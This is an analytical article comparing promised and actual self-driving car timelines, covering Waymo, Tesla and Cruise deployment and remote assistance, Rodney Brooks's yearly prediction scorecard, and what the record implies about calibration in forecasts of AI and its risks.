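# Self-driving car timelines as a calibration lesson for AI risk estimates

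## What was promised for self-driving cars and what is on the road

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that a computer steers, accelerates and brakes with no person at the controls. In the mid-2010s, companies began promising the public such cars, mostly by around 2020, but did not deliver them on time. People now cite these missed dates in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) in general. Some engineers and roboticists hold that forecasts of AI powerful enough to do serious harm repeat the mistake of setting a confident date after a striking demonstration, without allowing for the years of dull work that follow. They think such AI will be slow to arrive and that estimates of the danger from it, including the risk of human extinction, are too high. Their opponents think that one late product is weak evidence about AI in general, or that software without a body avoids most of the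 problems that delayed the cars.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 30% of the events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen. If only 5% do, the forecaster is overconfident, however good the reasons sounded. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, because one missed date is compatible with almost any probability short of certainty. It also takes stated probabilities. Self-driving cars are an awkward example because the executives who made the promises named years but hardly ever gave probabilities.

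### Levels of automation and remote help

SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the car industry, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives and the car helps. A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the human has to watch the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions and hands control back to the human when those conditions end. A Level 4 car never needs a human to take over, but it drives itself only within set limits of place and weather. A Level 5 car would drive itself without those limits. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that nobody yet claims to have reached Level 5.

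Every driverless taxi service in the United States also relies on remote assistance, in which human staff advise a car when it asks for help but do not steer it in real time. Brooks describes what was probably an example. In November 2025 an empty taxi came down his steep street in San Francisco and tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load hanging off the back, while Brooks walked toward the taxi to keep it away. It then stood still for a while, turned until it was at about 45 degrees to the slope, paused, and drove off uphill. He infers that a person in an operations centre had picked a point on the road for the car to reach, and that the software worked out the rest of the route.

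Brooks thinks that a car that needs such advice falls somewhat short of Level 4, but SAE's own standard distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving and allows remote assistance in a Level 4 vehicle. The economic point behind his objection holds either way, because driverless taxis were supposed to save the driver's wages, and remote staff cost money too.

### From the desert races to the promises

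The modern effort goes back to three races that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held between 2004 and 2007. In March 2004 robot vehicles attempted a course of about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert for a prize of $1 million. None finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's was the fastest. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base in California, where vehicles had to handle other traffic, junctions and parking. Six teams finished. Google hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 started its own project, which became Waymo, a company under Google's parent Alphabet, in 2016.

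Self-driving cars went from covering seven miles of desert to driving through mock city traffic in under four years, and people who had watched this happen understandably expected the remaining progress to be quick. In a 2015 talk Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure that his elder son, who would reach driving age in four and a half years, would not need a licence. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a high volume of cars without steering wheels or pedals in ride-hailing fleets in 2021. General Motors (GM) told investors in late 2017 to expect a driverless service in large cities in 2019. In March 2018 Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover described a plan for up to 20,000 electric cars, enough for a million trips a day. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New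 York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road in 2020.

Brooks reprints a 2017 chart of twenty such predictions by major executives. Eighteen had target years of 2025 or earlier. By his count, none of those had come true by January 2026, when some were seven years overdue.

None of the eighteen predictions came true. If each had carried an independent 30% chance, all eighteen would fail about once in six hundred tries, so even a modest reading of what the executives meant makes them look badly overconfident. But the predictions were not independent. They all depended on software that could be relied on in ordinary traffic, and when that was late they failed together. The tally is strong evidence that one industry misjudged one technology, but as evidence about technological forecasting in general, it is closer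 to a single observation than to eighteen. Chief executives also announce dates partly to attract investors and engineers, so those dates may not have matched what their own staff privately expected.

The meaning of "self-driving car" has also changed. Brooks recalls that when the executives made their promises, the term meant any car that could operate with no driver on board and no remote driver, and people pictured a family owning one. It now mostly refers to a taxi service that feels like Uber without a person in the driver's seat. Someone who has ridden in one of these taxis may find Brooks's verdict of "none" perverse, and much of that disagreement comes from the change in meaning.

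### How Cruise ended and how Tesla's dates slipped

Cruise, GM's subsidiary, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. It began charging passengers in San Francisco in June 2022, three years after the date GM had given investors. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise vehicle then dragged her beneath it. The company was, in Brooks's words, not entirely forthcoming about this and other problems. California suspended its permits within weeks. GM halted the service in late 2023 and disbanded it in December 2024. Cruise also admitted that people had been intervening remotely a few percent of the time.

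Tesla took longer to get started and has missed more dates. The software it sells to car owners as Full Self-Driving (FSD) still requires the driver to supervise. In June 2025 it opened a taxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the front passenger seat of every car. Brooks tracks the promises made over the next six months. In October Musk said that the service, which had about 30 vehicles, would have 500 in Austin by the end of the year. By November he was talking about doubling the fleet. He had also said that the service would expand to Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston in 2025. By Brooks's account, Tesla ended the year without the permits to run even the supervised Austin arrangement in any of those cities.

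Musk had also said that all the Austin cars would lose their safety monitors by the end of 2025. That seems to have happened in August 2026. According to Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026), a crowdsourced tracker logged 170 rides in 54 different cars in the city over two weeks, all without a monitor. Engadget cautions that some earlier Tesla rides that looked unsupervised had remote human drivers, which is different from remote assistance. Tesla's fleet was also small. In June, Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) put Tesla at roughly 50 vehicles there and Waymo at more than 250.

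Tesla's driverless service has grown fast since the summer. On 3 September the company announced its first million miles without supervision, up from 380,000 in late July, as Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reported; Waymo had passed 200 million. By December Tesla claimed 10 million miles and service in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry a safety monitor. Texas keeps a register of driverless vehicles, on which Tesla had 1,507 and Waymo 1,321 on 17 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Registered cars are not necessarily carrying riders, however, and a company can add many to the list quickly, as Tesla did when it registered two hundred that afternoon.

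### What is running in late 2026

Waymo is by far the larger service. It opened driverless taxis to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, and has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024. It was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 a week in March 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays TechCrunch. In February 2026 it had reported more than 400,000 rides a week and a total of 15 million rides in 2025, three times the 2024 total, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026).

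The number of cities Waymo operates in has risen even more abruptly, from five at the start of January 2026 to ten by March. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 in early September, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) gave 15 in November. Other tallies differ by one or two, depending on whether San Jose counts separately from San Francisco.

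In September, about two-thirds of Waymo's fleet worked in three of its fifteen cities, and many of the other services were small and had only just begun. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) includes a table of the fleet by city, taken from Bloomberg, that adds up to at least 3,800 vehicles. Engadget's figure is about 4,000. San Francisco had more than 1,200 vehicles, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500, while San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had a few dozen each.

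A service can also open in a city well before ordinary residents can get a ride. Waymo launched in Dallas in February 2026 for people on an interest list and opened to everyone on 4 August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026) of that date. It had not yet begun fully autonomous testing on the city's freeways, the last step before it could take riders there. Residents of San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa had to wait until 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026) for that day. Service is also limited in the oldest markets. The Bay Area zone now covers 350 square miles, according to KALW's *Waymo expands service in South Bay* (2026), up from 260 a year earlier. In Los Angeles the cars still do not serve the main airport. For more than two months in 2026, Waymo kept all its vehicles off freeways.

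The best check on Waymo's claims comes from California, where the company has to report its operations to the Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) examines the filing for July to September. Waymo completed 4.08 million driverless rides in the state that quarter, including 1,528,823 in September, its busiest month so far, or about 357,000 a week. At that rate, cities outside California need to supply only about 150,000 rides a week for the national total to reach half a million, so Waymo's headline figure is believable. The filing does not support the 4 million rides a month in Herger's title. He extrapolated from 1.4 million a month in the Bay Area alone, which is nearly as many as Waymo completed in the whole state in September.

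Growth within California has slowed. The quarter's total was 3% below the previous quarter's, partly because July and August were weak while the freeway pause was ending. September was only about 8% above April's weekly peak, though it was 50% above September 2025. The cars drove 18% more miles, and 47.9% of those miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. Hubbard's possible explanations are that the fleet has grown faster than demand, that cars are positioning themselves for new territory, and that the freeway pause is still having an effect, but the data are not enough to determine which is right.

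According to the same filing, Waymo recorded 161,824 stops in which its remote team helped a car. That is about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles or so, and the rate per mile did not fall between the second quarter and the third. Such stops are rare for any one passenger, but the fleet still makes about 1,750 a day in one state. Brooks had written in January that the companies do not advertise how often their remote teams intervene, and that the rate was believed to be once every few miles. That is far more often than Waymo reports, but the two figures may not count the same thing, since a car could conceivably send a question and get an answer without stopping.

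As far as outsiders can tell, the service does not pay for itself either. Alphabet does not publish separate accounts for Waymo, but the division that contains it took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Some of that loss comes from other ventures in the division, but driverless taxis are among the division's main sources of revenue, and its total revenue is small.

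Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs vehicles without a steering wheel in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. As of January 2026, its rides were free and open only to people who had applied, and Brooks placed it about two years behind Waymo. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported around 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller fleets there and abroad. These are the companies' own figures and are a year old, but they are good evidence that driverless taxis are not limited to one exceptionally rich American firm.

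### Three targets that share a name

Much of the disagreement over whether self-driving cars have "arrived" disappears once the target is specified. Driverless taxis exist in limited areas. Waymo was running them in one set of suburbs in 2020, and both Waymo and Cruise were carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2022. The delay was three years against GM's date for a large city and somewhat less against Urmson's hope for his son. This target remains unmet only if, as Brooks holds, remote advice disqualifies a car. His view is a defensible reading of what the public understood in 2017, but a strained way to describe a service that gave four million rides in one state in three months with nobody in the driver's seat.

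Running a service across many cities is harder, and such a service began to emerge only in 2026. Ten of Waymo's fifteen cities opened this year, including all five that it had promised at the start of the year. In Denver, Waymo faces its first winter of regular snow. Ridership is still far below what the industry once described. Waymo provides half a million rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, which is 7% of the million a day in the 2018 plan. Its whole fleet is a fifth of the 20,000 cars in that plan. Waymo has also continued to set ambitious targets. Infobae reports that it intended to add more than 20 cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo, and by early December it had added about half that number.

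Many people took the promises to mean a private car that could drive itself anywhere, and no such car exists. The closest is Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals that has carried paying riders in Austin since September 2026. On 13 November Tesla began taking orders from invited private buyers at $29,990, plus a compulsory subscription of $299 a month. Owners can use the car only inside Tesla's own taxi zones in Texas and Florida (IBTimes Australia, *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab*, 2026). Federal regulators are asking how Tesla decided that the car meets safety standards written for cars with manual controls. At the annual shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said that Tesla would sell "a few" before the end of the month. He also said that the company had not finished the software an owner would need to free a stuck car (Levin, *Tesla Will Sell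 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*). For now, Tesla's staff move stuck cars remotely (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026).

Tesla's current target for unsupervised driving in cars that people already own is the second quarter of 2027. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), relaying Electrek, reports that owners will be able to add their cars to Tesla's taxi network, which will drive them unsupervised in the places where it already operates. This is much narrower than the promise of 2016, and it excludes cars with the older HW3 computer, even those whose owners paid for FSD years ago. Musk's own forecast is broader. He told the December meeting that unsupervised driving would work worldwide in 2027, governments permitting, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes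 Center Stage* (2026). That would be ten years after the date he first gave for a Tesla to cross the United States by itself.

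## The roboticist's case: Rodney Brooks's forecasts and yearly scorecard

On 1 January 2018, before the deadlines for most of the industry's promises had passed, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. Brooks (2022) recalled in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that the press and the public expected both what they hoped for and what they feared from these technologies to happen soon, and that he wanted to temper those expectations. He promised to grade his predictions every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

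When Brooks says that a demonstration is a long way from a product, he draws on his own experience of building and selling robots. He has worked in AI since January 1976, ran the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company, Robust.AI, makes robots for warehouses and factories.

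### Four speeds of change

Brooks thinks people forecast technology badly because they watch one process and assume another runs at the same speed. He separates four such processes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026): research, hype, deployment and the reshaping of an economy.

Research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take far longer. Brooks gives the example of neural networks. Researchers published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943 and settled on roughly the present form in 1960. Networks with many layers ("deep learning") overtook older methods for labelling images in 2012, and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, followed about a decade later. Once an idea works in the laboratory, improvements may arrive every six months, so anyone who starts watching then sees only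 the fast progress.

Hype moves even faster. Brooks reports that in mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). A year later, almost every bus carried AI advertisements, nearly all of them about agents.

Deployment is slow even for software, which costs nothing to copy, because businesses have to change how they work to use it. Brooks puts the usual time at twenty years or more. The free operating system Linux began in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Hardware takes longer. In 1987 Brooks heard the engineer Ernst Dickmanns describe a car that drove itself on a motorway outside Munich. Thirty-nine years later Brooks took a driverless taxi home in San Francisco, and it dropped him off at the wrong place. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, from April 2025, Brooks describes a contribution he made forty years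 earlier to a field now central to drones and mobile robots. It took thirty years to start becoming practical.

Changing a whole economy takes longest. Brooks estimates that electrification, air transport and container shipping each needed more than fifty years of continuous large-scale use to do so, and he sees no reason why AI should replace much of human labour in ten years.

A reader of the August 2026 post objected that the cycles seemed to be getting shorter, so ten years might now bring as much progress as twenty or fifty once did. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and compared it to the wish to be alive when Jesus returns. His answer may explain why people want to believe in a speed-up, but it is not evidence that the speeds are constant. His own scorecard includes rapid growth that he says he did not foresee. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket,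 a very complex piece of hardware, 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, which is growth of about 38% a year for eight years. This suggests a wide spread around Brooks's usual figure, which he gives without a range, though one rocket does not overturn a pattern drawn from many technologies.

### From driverless cars to general AI

Brooks linked self-driving cars directly to AI timelines in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, published in May 2019. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), he means a machine with human-level capabilities. He argued that such a machine should be able to drive, but that driving takes less than full human intelligence, so AGI should not arrive before driverless cars do. Chris Urmson, who had once hoped that his son would not need a licence, was by then saying that driverless cars would join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks concluded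 that AGI was at least that far away and probably much further.

Brooks's own date for AGI was later than almost anyone's. The writer Martin Ford asked 18 people in the field when AGI would arrive, and their average answer was 2099. Brooks said 2200, which raised the average by about six years. He added that he wished he had said 2300, the year he was using in his talks.

If Urmson meant that it would take 30 to 50 years to build a machine that could drive, the conclusion follows. But a reader replied with several interviews from the same period in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50. Brooks accused the reader of "mining words" and insisted that Urmson was talking about Level 5. The quoted words support the reader more than Brooks. A slow phase-in would not mean that AGI is far off, because engineers could build a general AI in one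 laboratory decades before most cars on the road drove themselves. Brooks's central complaint about other forecasters is that they confuse research with deployment.

Both sides of that exchange were partly right. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in San Francisco by 2022, within Urmson's five years. But Urmson had also spoken of tens of thousands of vehicles by about 2021. Brooks said flatly that this would not happen, and Waymo's whole fleet is still around 4,000. A narrower version of the argument survives. Nobody claims to have reached Level 5 driving, so no machine yet matches people at everything they do. That limits claims about AGI as Brooks defines it, but it limits claims about dangerous AI only if a machine has to match people at everything, including driving, before it can do great harm.

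Even so, Brooks argues in the 2019 post that if AGI is a long way off, nobody can say anything sensible today about its promise or dangers, because people will have to rebuild their world long before it arrives. He lists climate change, plastics in the oceans and ageing populations as threats that are already approaching.

He had given fuller reasons in a 2017 essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. One sin is imagining magic, where people picture a technology so far beyond today's that it has no limits. Nobody can then refute any claim about what it will do, including the claim that it will wipe us out. Another sin is what he calls Hollywood scenarios, after films in which the world is unchanged except for one astonishing invention. Brooks expects people to meet mildly troublesome machines long before malevolent ones, and to adjust both the machines and the world as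 they go. The seventh sin is underestimating how long deployment takes.

In his point about magic, Brooks fairly demands that people who predict catastrophe say how it would come about. His point about Hollywood depends on change being as slow as he expects. A series of small warnings protects people only if they have time to act between them, so anyone who doubts Brooks's timings has less reason to share his calm.

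### How the scorecard works

The 2018 predictions use three labels. "No earlier than" a year means the event will not happen before that year. "By" a year means it will have happened by then. "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. Some predictions have both a "no earlier than" year and a "by" year, which together give a window. Brooks has never edited the original wording. When a prediction's date arrives, or sooner if the outcome is already clear, he marks it as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

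In January 2025 Brooks added a category he calls "hemming and hawing". It covers predicted events that seem to have happened early but, in his judgment, fall short of what everyone had expected, usually because people are quietly helping the machine.

Brooks retired the long tables in July 2026. His *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) graded seven more predictions before their dates arrived and left 19 open, including five marked "not in my lifetime". The table below gives a sample.

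| Prediction of 2018 | Date | State of things in 2026 | Brooks's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere in their area | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo has something close to it in San Francisco | Hemming and hawing |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo serves 15 cities | Accurate |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Accurate |
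| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Slow progress | Open |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration that Brooks accepts | Product dates open |
| A robot that carries a package from the van to inside the front door | Demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration, by Brooks's account | Accurate |
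| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | LLMs | Accurate |

The electric-car prediction is the clearest example. Electric cars' share of sales peaked at 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, as buyers rushed to claim a federal tax credit before it ended, and then fell. Four years earlier, someone had cited this prediction as proof that Brooks was too pessimistic to trust on self-driving cars.

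His grade on the fifty cities also looks likely to stand, although he worked from old figures. He argued in July that Waymo would have to go from doubling its cities in 2026 to quintupling them in 2027. Waymo had already finished the doubling by March and has since reached 15 cities. It would still need to more than triple that number by the end of 2027, and Brooks has not heard of any plan to do so.

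The evidence on robots is mostly Brooks's own survey of the field. He reports that suction grippers have become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles, while jointed hands have barely improved. No one has demonstrated a home robot that can handle clutter and even a single step. In 2019, a carmaker and a robot company made a film in which a humanoid robot climbs out of a van and delivers a package to a front stoop with three steps. Seven years later, Brooks thinks real robots are not much closer to doing even that.

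Brooks should have given his "next big thing" prediction a lower grade, by the standard he set before he knew the outcome. In January 2022 he reviewed the candidates, including transformers, the network design on which LLMs run. They all seemed to him to be derivatives of deep learning. If that was all that came along, he wrote, he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade". He said something was going on with language models, but nothing as important as people imagined. Two years later he named LLMs as the next big thing and marked the prediction accurate. He was right that a new wave would arrive in 2023 and that its key paper already existed. But he had predicted something "beyond deep learning", and LLMs are deep neural networks, as he explains elsewhere in the 2026 scorecard.

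### Does a taxi with remote help count as driverless?

The most contested grade is for his 2032 taxi prediction. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like what he had predicted, eight years early. He did not grade the prediction as too pessimistic, because there were "humans in the loop".

In calvinfo's Hacker News thread, *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a commenter called bhelkey called this "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering" and cited California reports in which Waymo drove about 10,000 miles for every disengagement. Another commenter, strange_quark, answered that the companies, not Brooks, were doing the lawyering. A disengagement means that a car has gone back to full manual control, so the figure doesn't count remote advice. Bhelkey accepted the correction and said that a car that needed help every ten or twenty minutes would not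 deserve to be called Level 4.

Bhelkey made a similar complaint about the home robot. Brooks refuses to count small four-legged robots because, he says, they are unsafe around children and can do nothing useful once they have crossed the room. Neither condition was in the 2018 wording. This complaint matters less, since the only date that has passed is for a laboratory demonstration.

Brooks replies that his prediction about the taxis concerned what the industry had promised, which was cars that would drive themselves. He writes in the July post that people may be happy with what they got, but it was not what the companies had promised, and he wants credit for having said so. He counts three groups of workers supporting each Waymo car. Customer agents talk to riders. Remote staff can tell a car, for instance, to ignore a dead traffic light. Gig workers, who find the jobs through an app called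 Honk, go out and shut doors that passengers have left open, for around $20 a time. He adds that his own company's warehouse robots have no remote operations.

Brooks excluded remote operation before Waymo succeeded. In January 2019 he wrote that a driverless service meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". By 2022 his standard was much stricter, because it required that nobody be "in the loop at a company office", which rules out even people who give advice without operating the car. Waymo does meet all three criteria that he set out in May 2019 for saying that autonomous taxis were on the road: no safety driver, members of the public who choose the destination and pay, and ordinary streets shared with human drivers.

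In the July post, Brooks says the fifty-city prediction can now be met by services in which a remote person can intervene, because "the world has changed out from under me". If he applied that rule to all his taxi predictions, only the 2032 one would change from a debatable result to a clear miss. His "no earlier than 2021" for a first restricted service would still hold, because Cruise began charging passengers in San Francisco in 2022. So would his "no earlier than 2025" for ten cities, which Waymo reached in 2026.

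Brooks has a better defence of that item than the one he leads with. The prediction specified arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, as with an ordinary taxi, but Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him at his own door. During the ride in the summer of 2026, he spent more than twenty minutes on the phone to customer support, and the car still let him out elsewhere. This is a real but modest shortfall from the prediction's wording, whatever "driverless" means. A fair grade would be that most of what he described arrived eight years before his earliest date.

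### What the companies have disclosed about remote staff

For years outsiders could only guess how much help the cars needed. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask, and Waymo published some figures in reply. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any moment, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that was then driving over four million miles and giving over 400,000 rides a week. The agents answer questions sent by the cars rather than watching them continuously, and the driving software decides whether to use each answer. Waymo's letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) says a typical exchange takes seconds. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo also said that its staff had never moved a car remotely in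 its American road service, though they can move a stopped one in rare circumstances.

These numbers bear on the economic half of Brooks's objection, that paying remote staff uses up the savings from having no driver. With one agent for every 43 cars, each ride takes less than two minutes of paid agent time. Cleaners, chargers and the Honk workers add to the cost, but remote advice by itself costs far less than a driver would.

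*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which Markey's office released on 31 March, reports that all seven companies refused to tell him how often their cars request remote help. The first good figure, about one assisted stop every 200 miles, came from Waymo's California filing for July to September. That is one stop in about ten hours of city driving at 20 miles an hour. This rate easily meets bhelkey's threshold, but Brooks's estimate of once every few miles would not.

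The staffing level is consistent with either one request every 200 miles or one every four. In February, Waymo's fleet was driving roughly 400 miles a minute. At the lower rate, 70 agents would have shared two requests a minute and spent most of the day waiting. At the higher rate, they would have shared 100 a minute, which is hard work but possible if each takes seconds. Waymo may keep spare staff for bad days, or the cars may send many quick requests without stopping, which the filing would not show.

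On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the company had set them to ask staff for confirmation in some cases. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service. Brooks considers the confirmation requests a debugging feature that Waymo should have removed before scaling up. Waymo calls them a precaution from its early deployment and said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. On either account, the cars could cross the intersections, but the service failed because too few staff were available to confirm that they should.

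Remote advice can be wrong as well as slow. Every company assured Markey that its software would disregard a dangerous suggestion, but federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Tesla wrote to Markey that its staff may go beyond advice and, as a last resort, take direct control of a car at up to 10 miles an hour.

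In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), the safety researcher Phil Koopman argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, a description Waymo rejects. He sensibly concludes that the important question is whether the car and the remote assistant together are acceptably safe. For forecasters, too, the useful measure is how much human help the cars need per mile and how fast that falls. Brooks's yes-or-no label would stay the same if help fell from once every five miles, a figure commenters on Hacker News quote for Cruise in 2023, to once every 200.

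### "A little too optimistic"

In January 2026, Brooks judged that overall his predictions had "held up pretty well" and that he had been "a little too optimistic". Hiltzik, a sympathetic reader, had written in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, a Los Angeles Times column of January 2024, that the predictions had held up very well, and he largely accepted Brooks's own scoring.

The verdict seems odd, because a "no earlier than" date cannot strictly be too optimistic. A forecast of "no earlier than 2027" is correct even if the event happens in 2060. Brooks is treating his earliest dates as his best guesses too, which is honest, and he sometimes marks himself down as a result. For example, he had predicted special freeway lanes for driverless cars no earlier than 2021. They did not appear, and in 2022 he changed the grade from accurate to too optimistic. Nobody had been working on such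 lanes, and he asked whether he deserved any credit for predicting that they would not arrive.

If the dates are best guesses, however, Brooks erred in both directions. He was too optimistic about electric cars, freeway lanes, care robots for the elderly and landings on Mars, which needed public money, new infrastructure or machines that handle people and objects. He was too pessimistic about the driverless taxi, which mainly needed better perception and driving software on existing streets. He also played down language models in January 2022, less than a year before ChatGPT. Averaging these errors into "a little too optimistic" hides his pessimism about AI, which matters most to someone deciding how far to trust him on that subject, although a handful of items is not much to go on.

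His later revisions made the taxi forecast worse. He had predicted a first restricted service "no earlier than 2021". In January 2022 he graded that prediction as accurate, but added that it would probably turn out to have been "wildly optimistic". Cruise started charging passengers five months later. Brooks does not count Cruise, because of its remote staff, but on an ordinary reading of his prediction, the first forecast was almost exactly right and the correction was a mistake.

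Brooks also expected cities to begin by setting aside special areas for driverless cars, with somewhat different laws, as he said in a 2018 interview, Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*. Several of his predictions rest on that idea, including one that part of a major city would ban human drivers by 2031. He now thinks that prediction is in grave danger. Waymo instead taught its cars to share ordinary streets. If driverless cars could operate without changes to cities, a forecast that allowed time for those changes would put their arrival too late.

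In January 2023, Brooks wrote that self-driving taxis were "decades away from profitability", according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones*. That forecast is still unresolved, and nothing in Alphabet's accounts so far disproves it.

### Why the scorecard cannot measure calibration

Brooks predicted that the event would happen "no earlier than 2028" but did not put a probability on it. He could have meant that it had a 5% chance of happening sooner, or a 40% chance, and those are very different forecasts.

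The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so it requires a stated probability. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. If the event does not happen before 2028, the 5% forecast scores 0.05², or 0.0025, and the 40% forecast scores 0.16, which is 64 times as high. If it does happen before 2028, the 5% forecast scores about 0.90 and the 40% forecast scores 0.36.

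The same gap prevents any check of calibration over many items. Suppose a forecaster gives twenty "no earlier than" dates and two of the events happen early. The forecaster was well calibrated if he meant that each event had a 10% chance of happening early, badly overconfident if he meant 1%, and much too cautious if he meant 40%. In one earlier edition, Brooks counted 14 accurate predictions and one that was too pessimistic, but we can't tell from those totals whether he was well calibrated, overconfident or too cautious.

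The labels also make some predictions easy to get right. Of the 18 predictions in the table on cars, 15 are "no earlier than" and three are "not in my lifetime". Only the ban on human drivers also has a "by" date. All the others come out right if the event never happens, so someone who expected all technological progress to stop soon could have matched Brooks on nearly every line. Predictions with both dates are more informative, because the event can happen too early or too late, but he gave few of them. He also chose the questions and marks the answers himself. Commenters on Hacker News suggested stating a percentage for each prediction, or using forecasting contests and prediction markets, where someone else decides the outcome.

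The scorecard does allow Brooks to be compared with the executives, because people who name dates for the same event can be ranked even if they give no probabilities. Brooks's dates were much more accurate. His best forecast was a narrow one. In April 2019, when Elon Musk promised a million robotaxis for the following year, Brooks predicted that there would be no truly autonomous Tesla taxis on regular streets on 31 December 2020. The forecast had a date, a number and written criteria, and it was exactly right. Brooks's success against Musk is good evidence that the dates companies promised were too early, but it is much weaker evidence that a date of 2300 for AGI is sound.

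### The five predictions of 2025

In March 2025 Brooks made five new predictions, which run to 1 January 2036. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* drops the year-by-year dates and predicts what will and will not be true over the whole period.

- **Quantum computers:** the successful ones will imitate physical systems directly, for problems in materials and physics, and will not be general-purpose digital machines.
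- **Self-driving cars:** Waymo and Zoox will decide whether they succeed in the United States, and "no one else matters". The key measure will be how often humans intervene, because that will determine profit.
- **Humanoid robots:** the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" beside human hands beyond 2036, and walking humanoids will stay unsafe near people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanism.
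- **Neural computation:** researchers will find promising alternatives to the simple artificial neuron of 1960, but no clear winner will emerge.
- **LLMs:** useful ones will be able to show which data led to an answer, and developers will surround them with mechanisms that keep them boxed in.

Brooks's prediction about cars, that "no one else matters", already looks hard to defend, with nine years still to run. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". By November Tesla had more driverless vehicles on the Texas register than Waymo, although its driverless mileage is still a small fraction of Waymo's.

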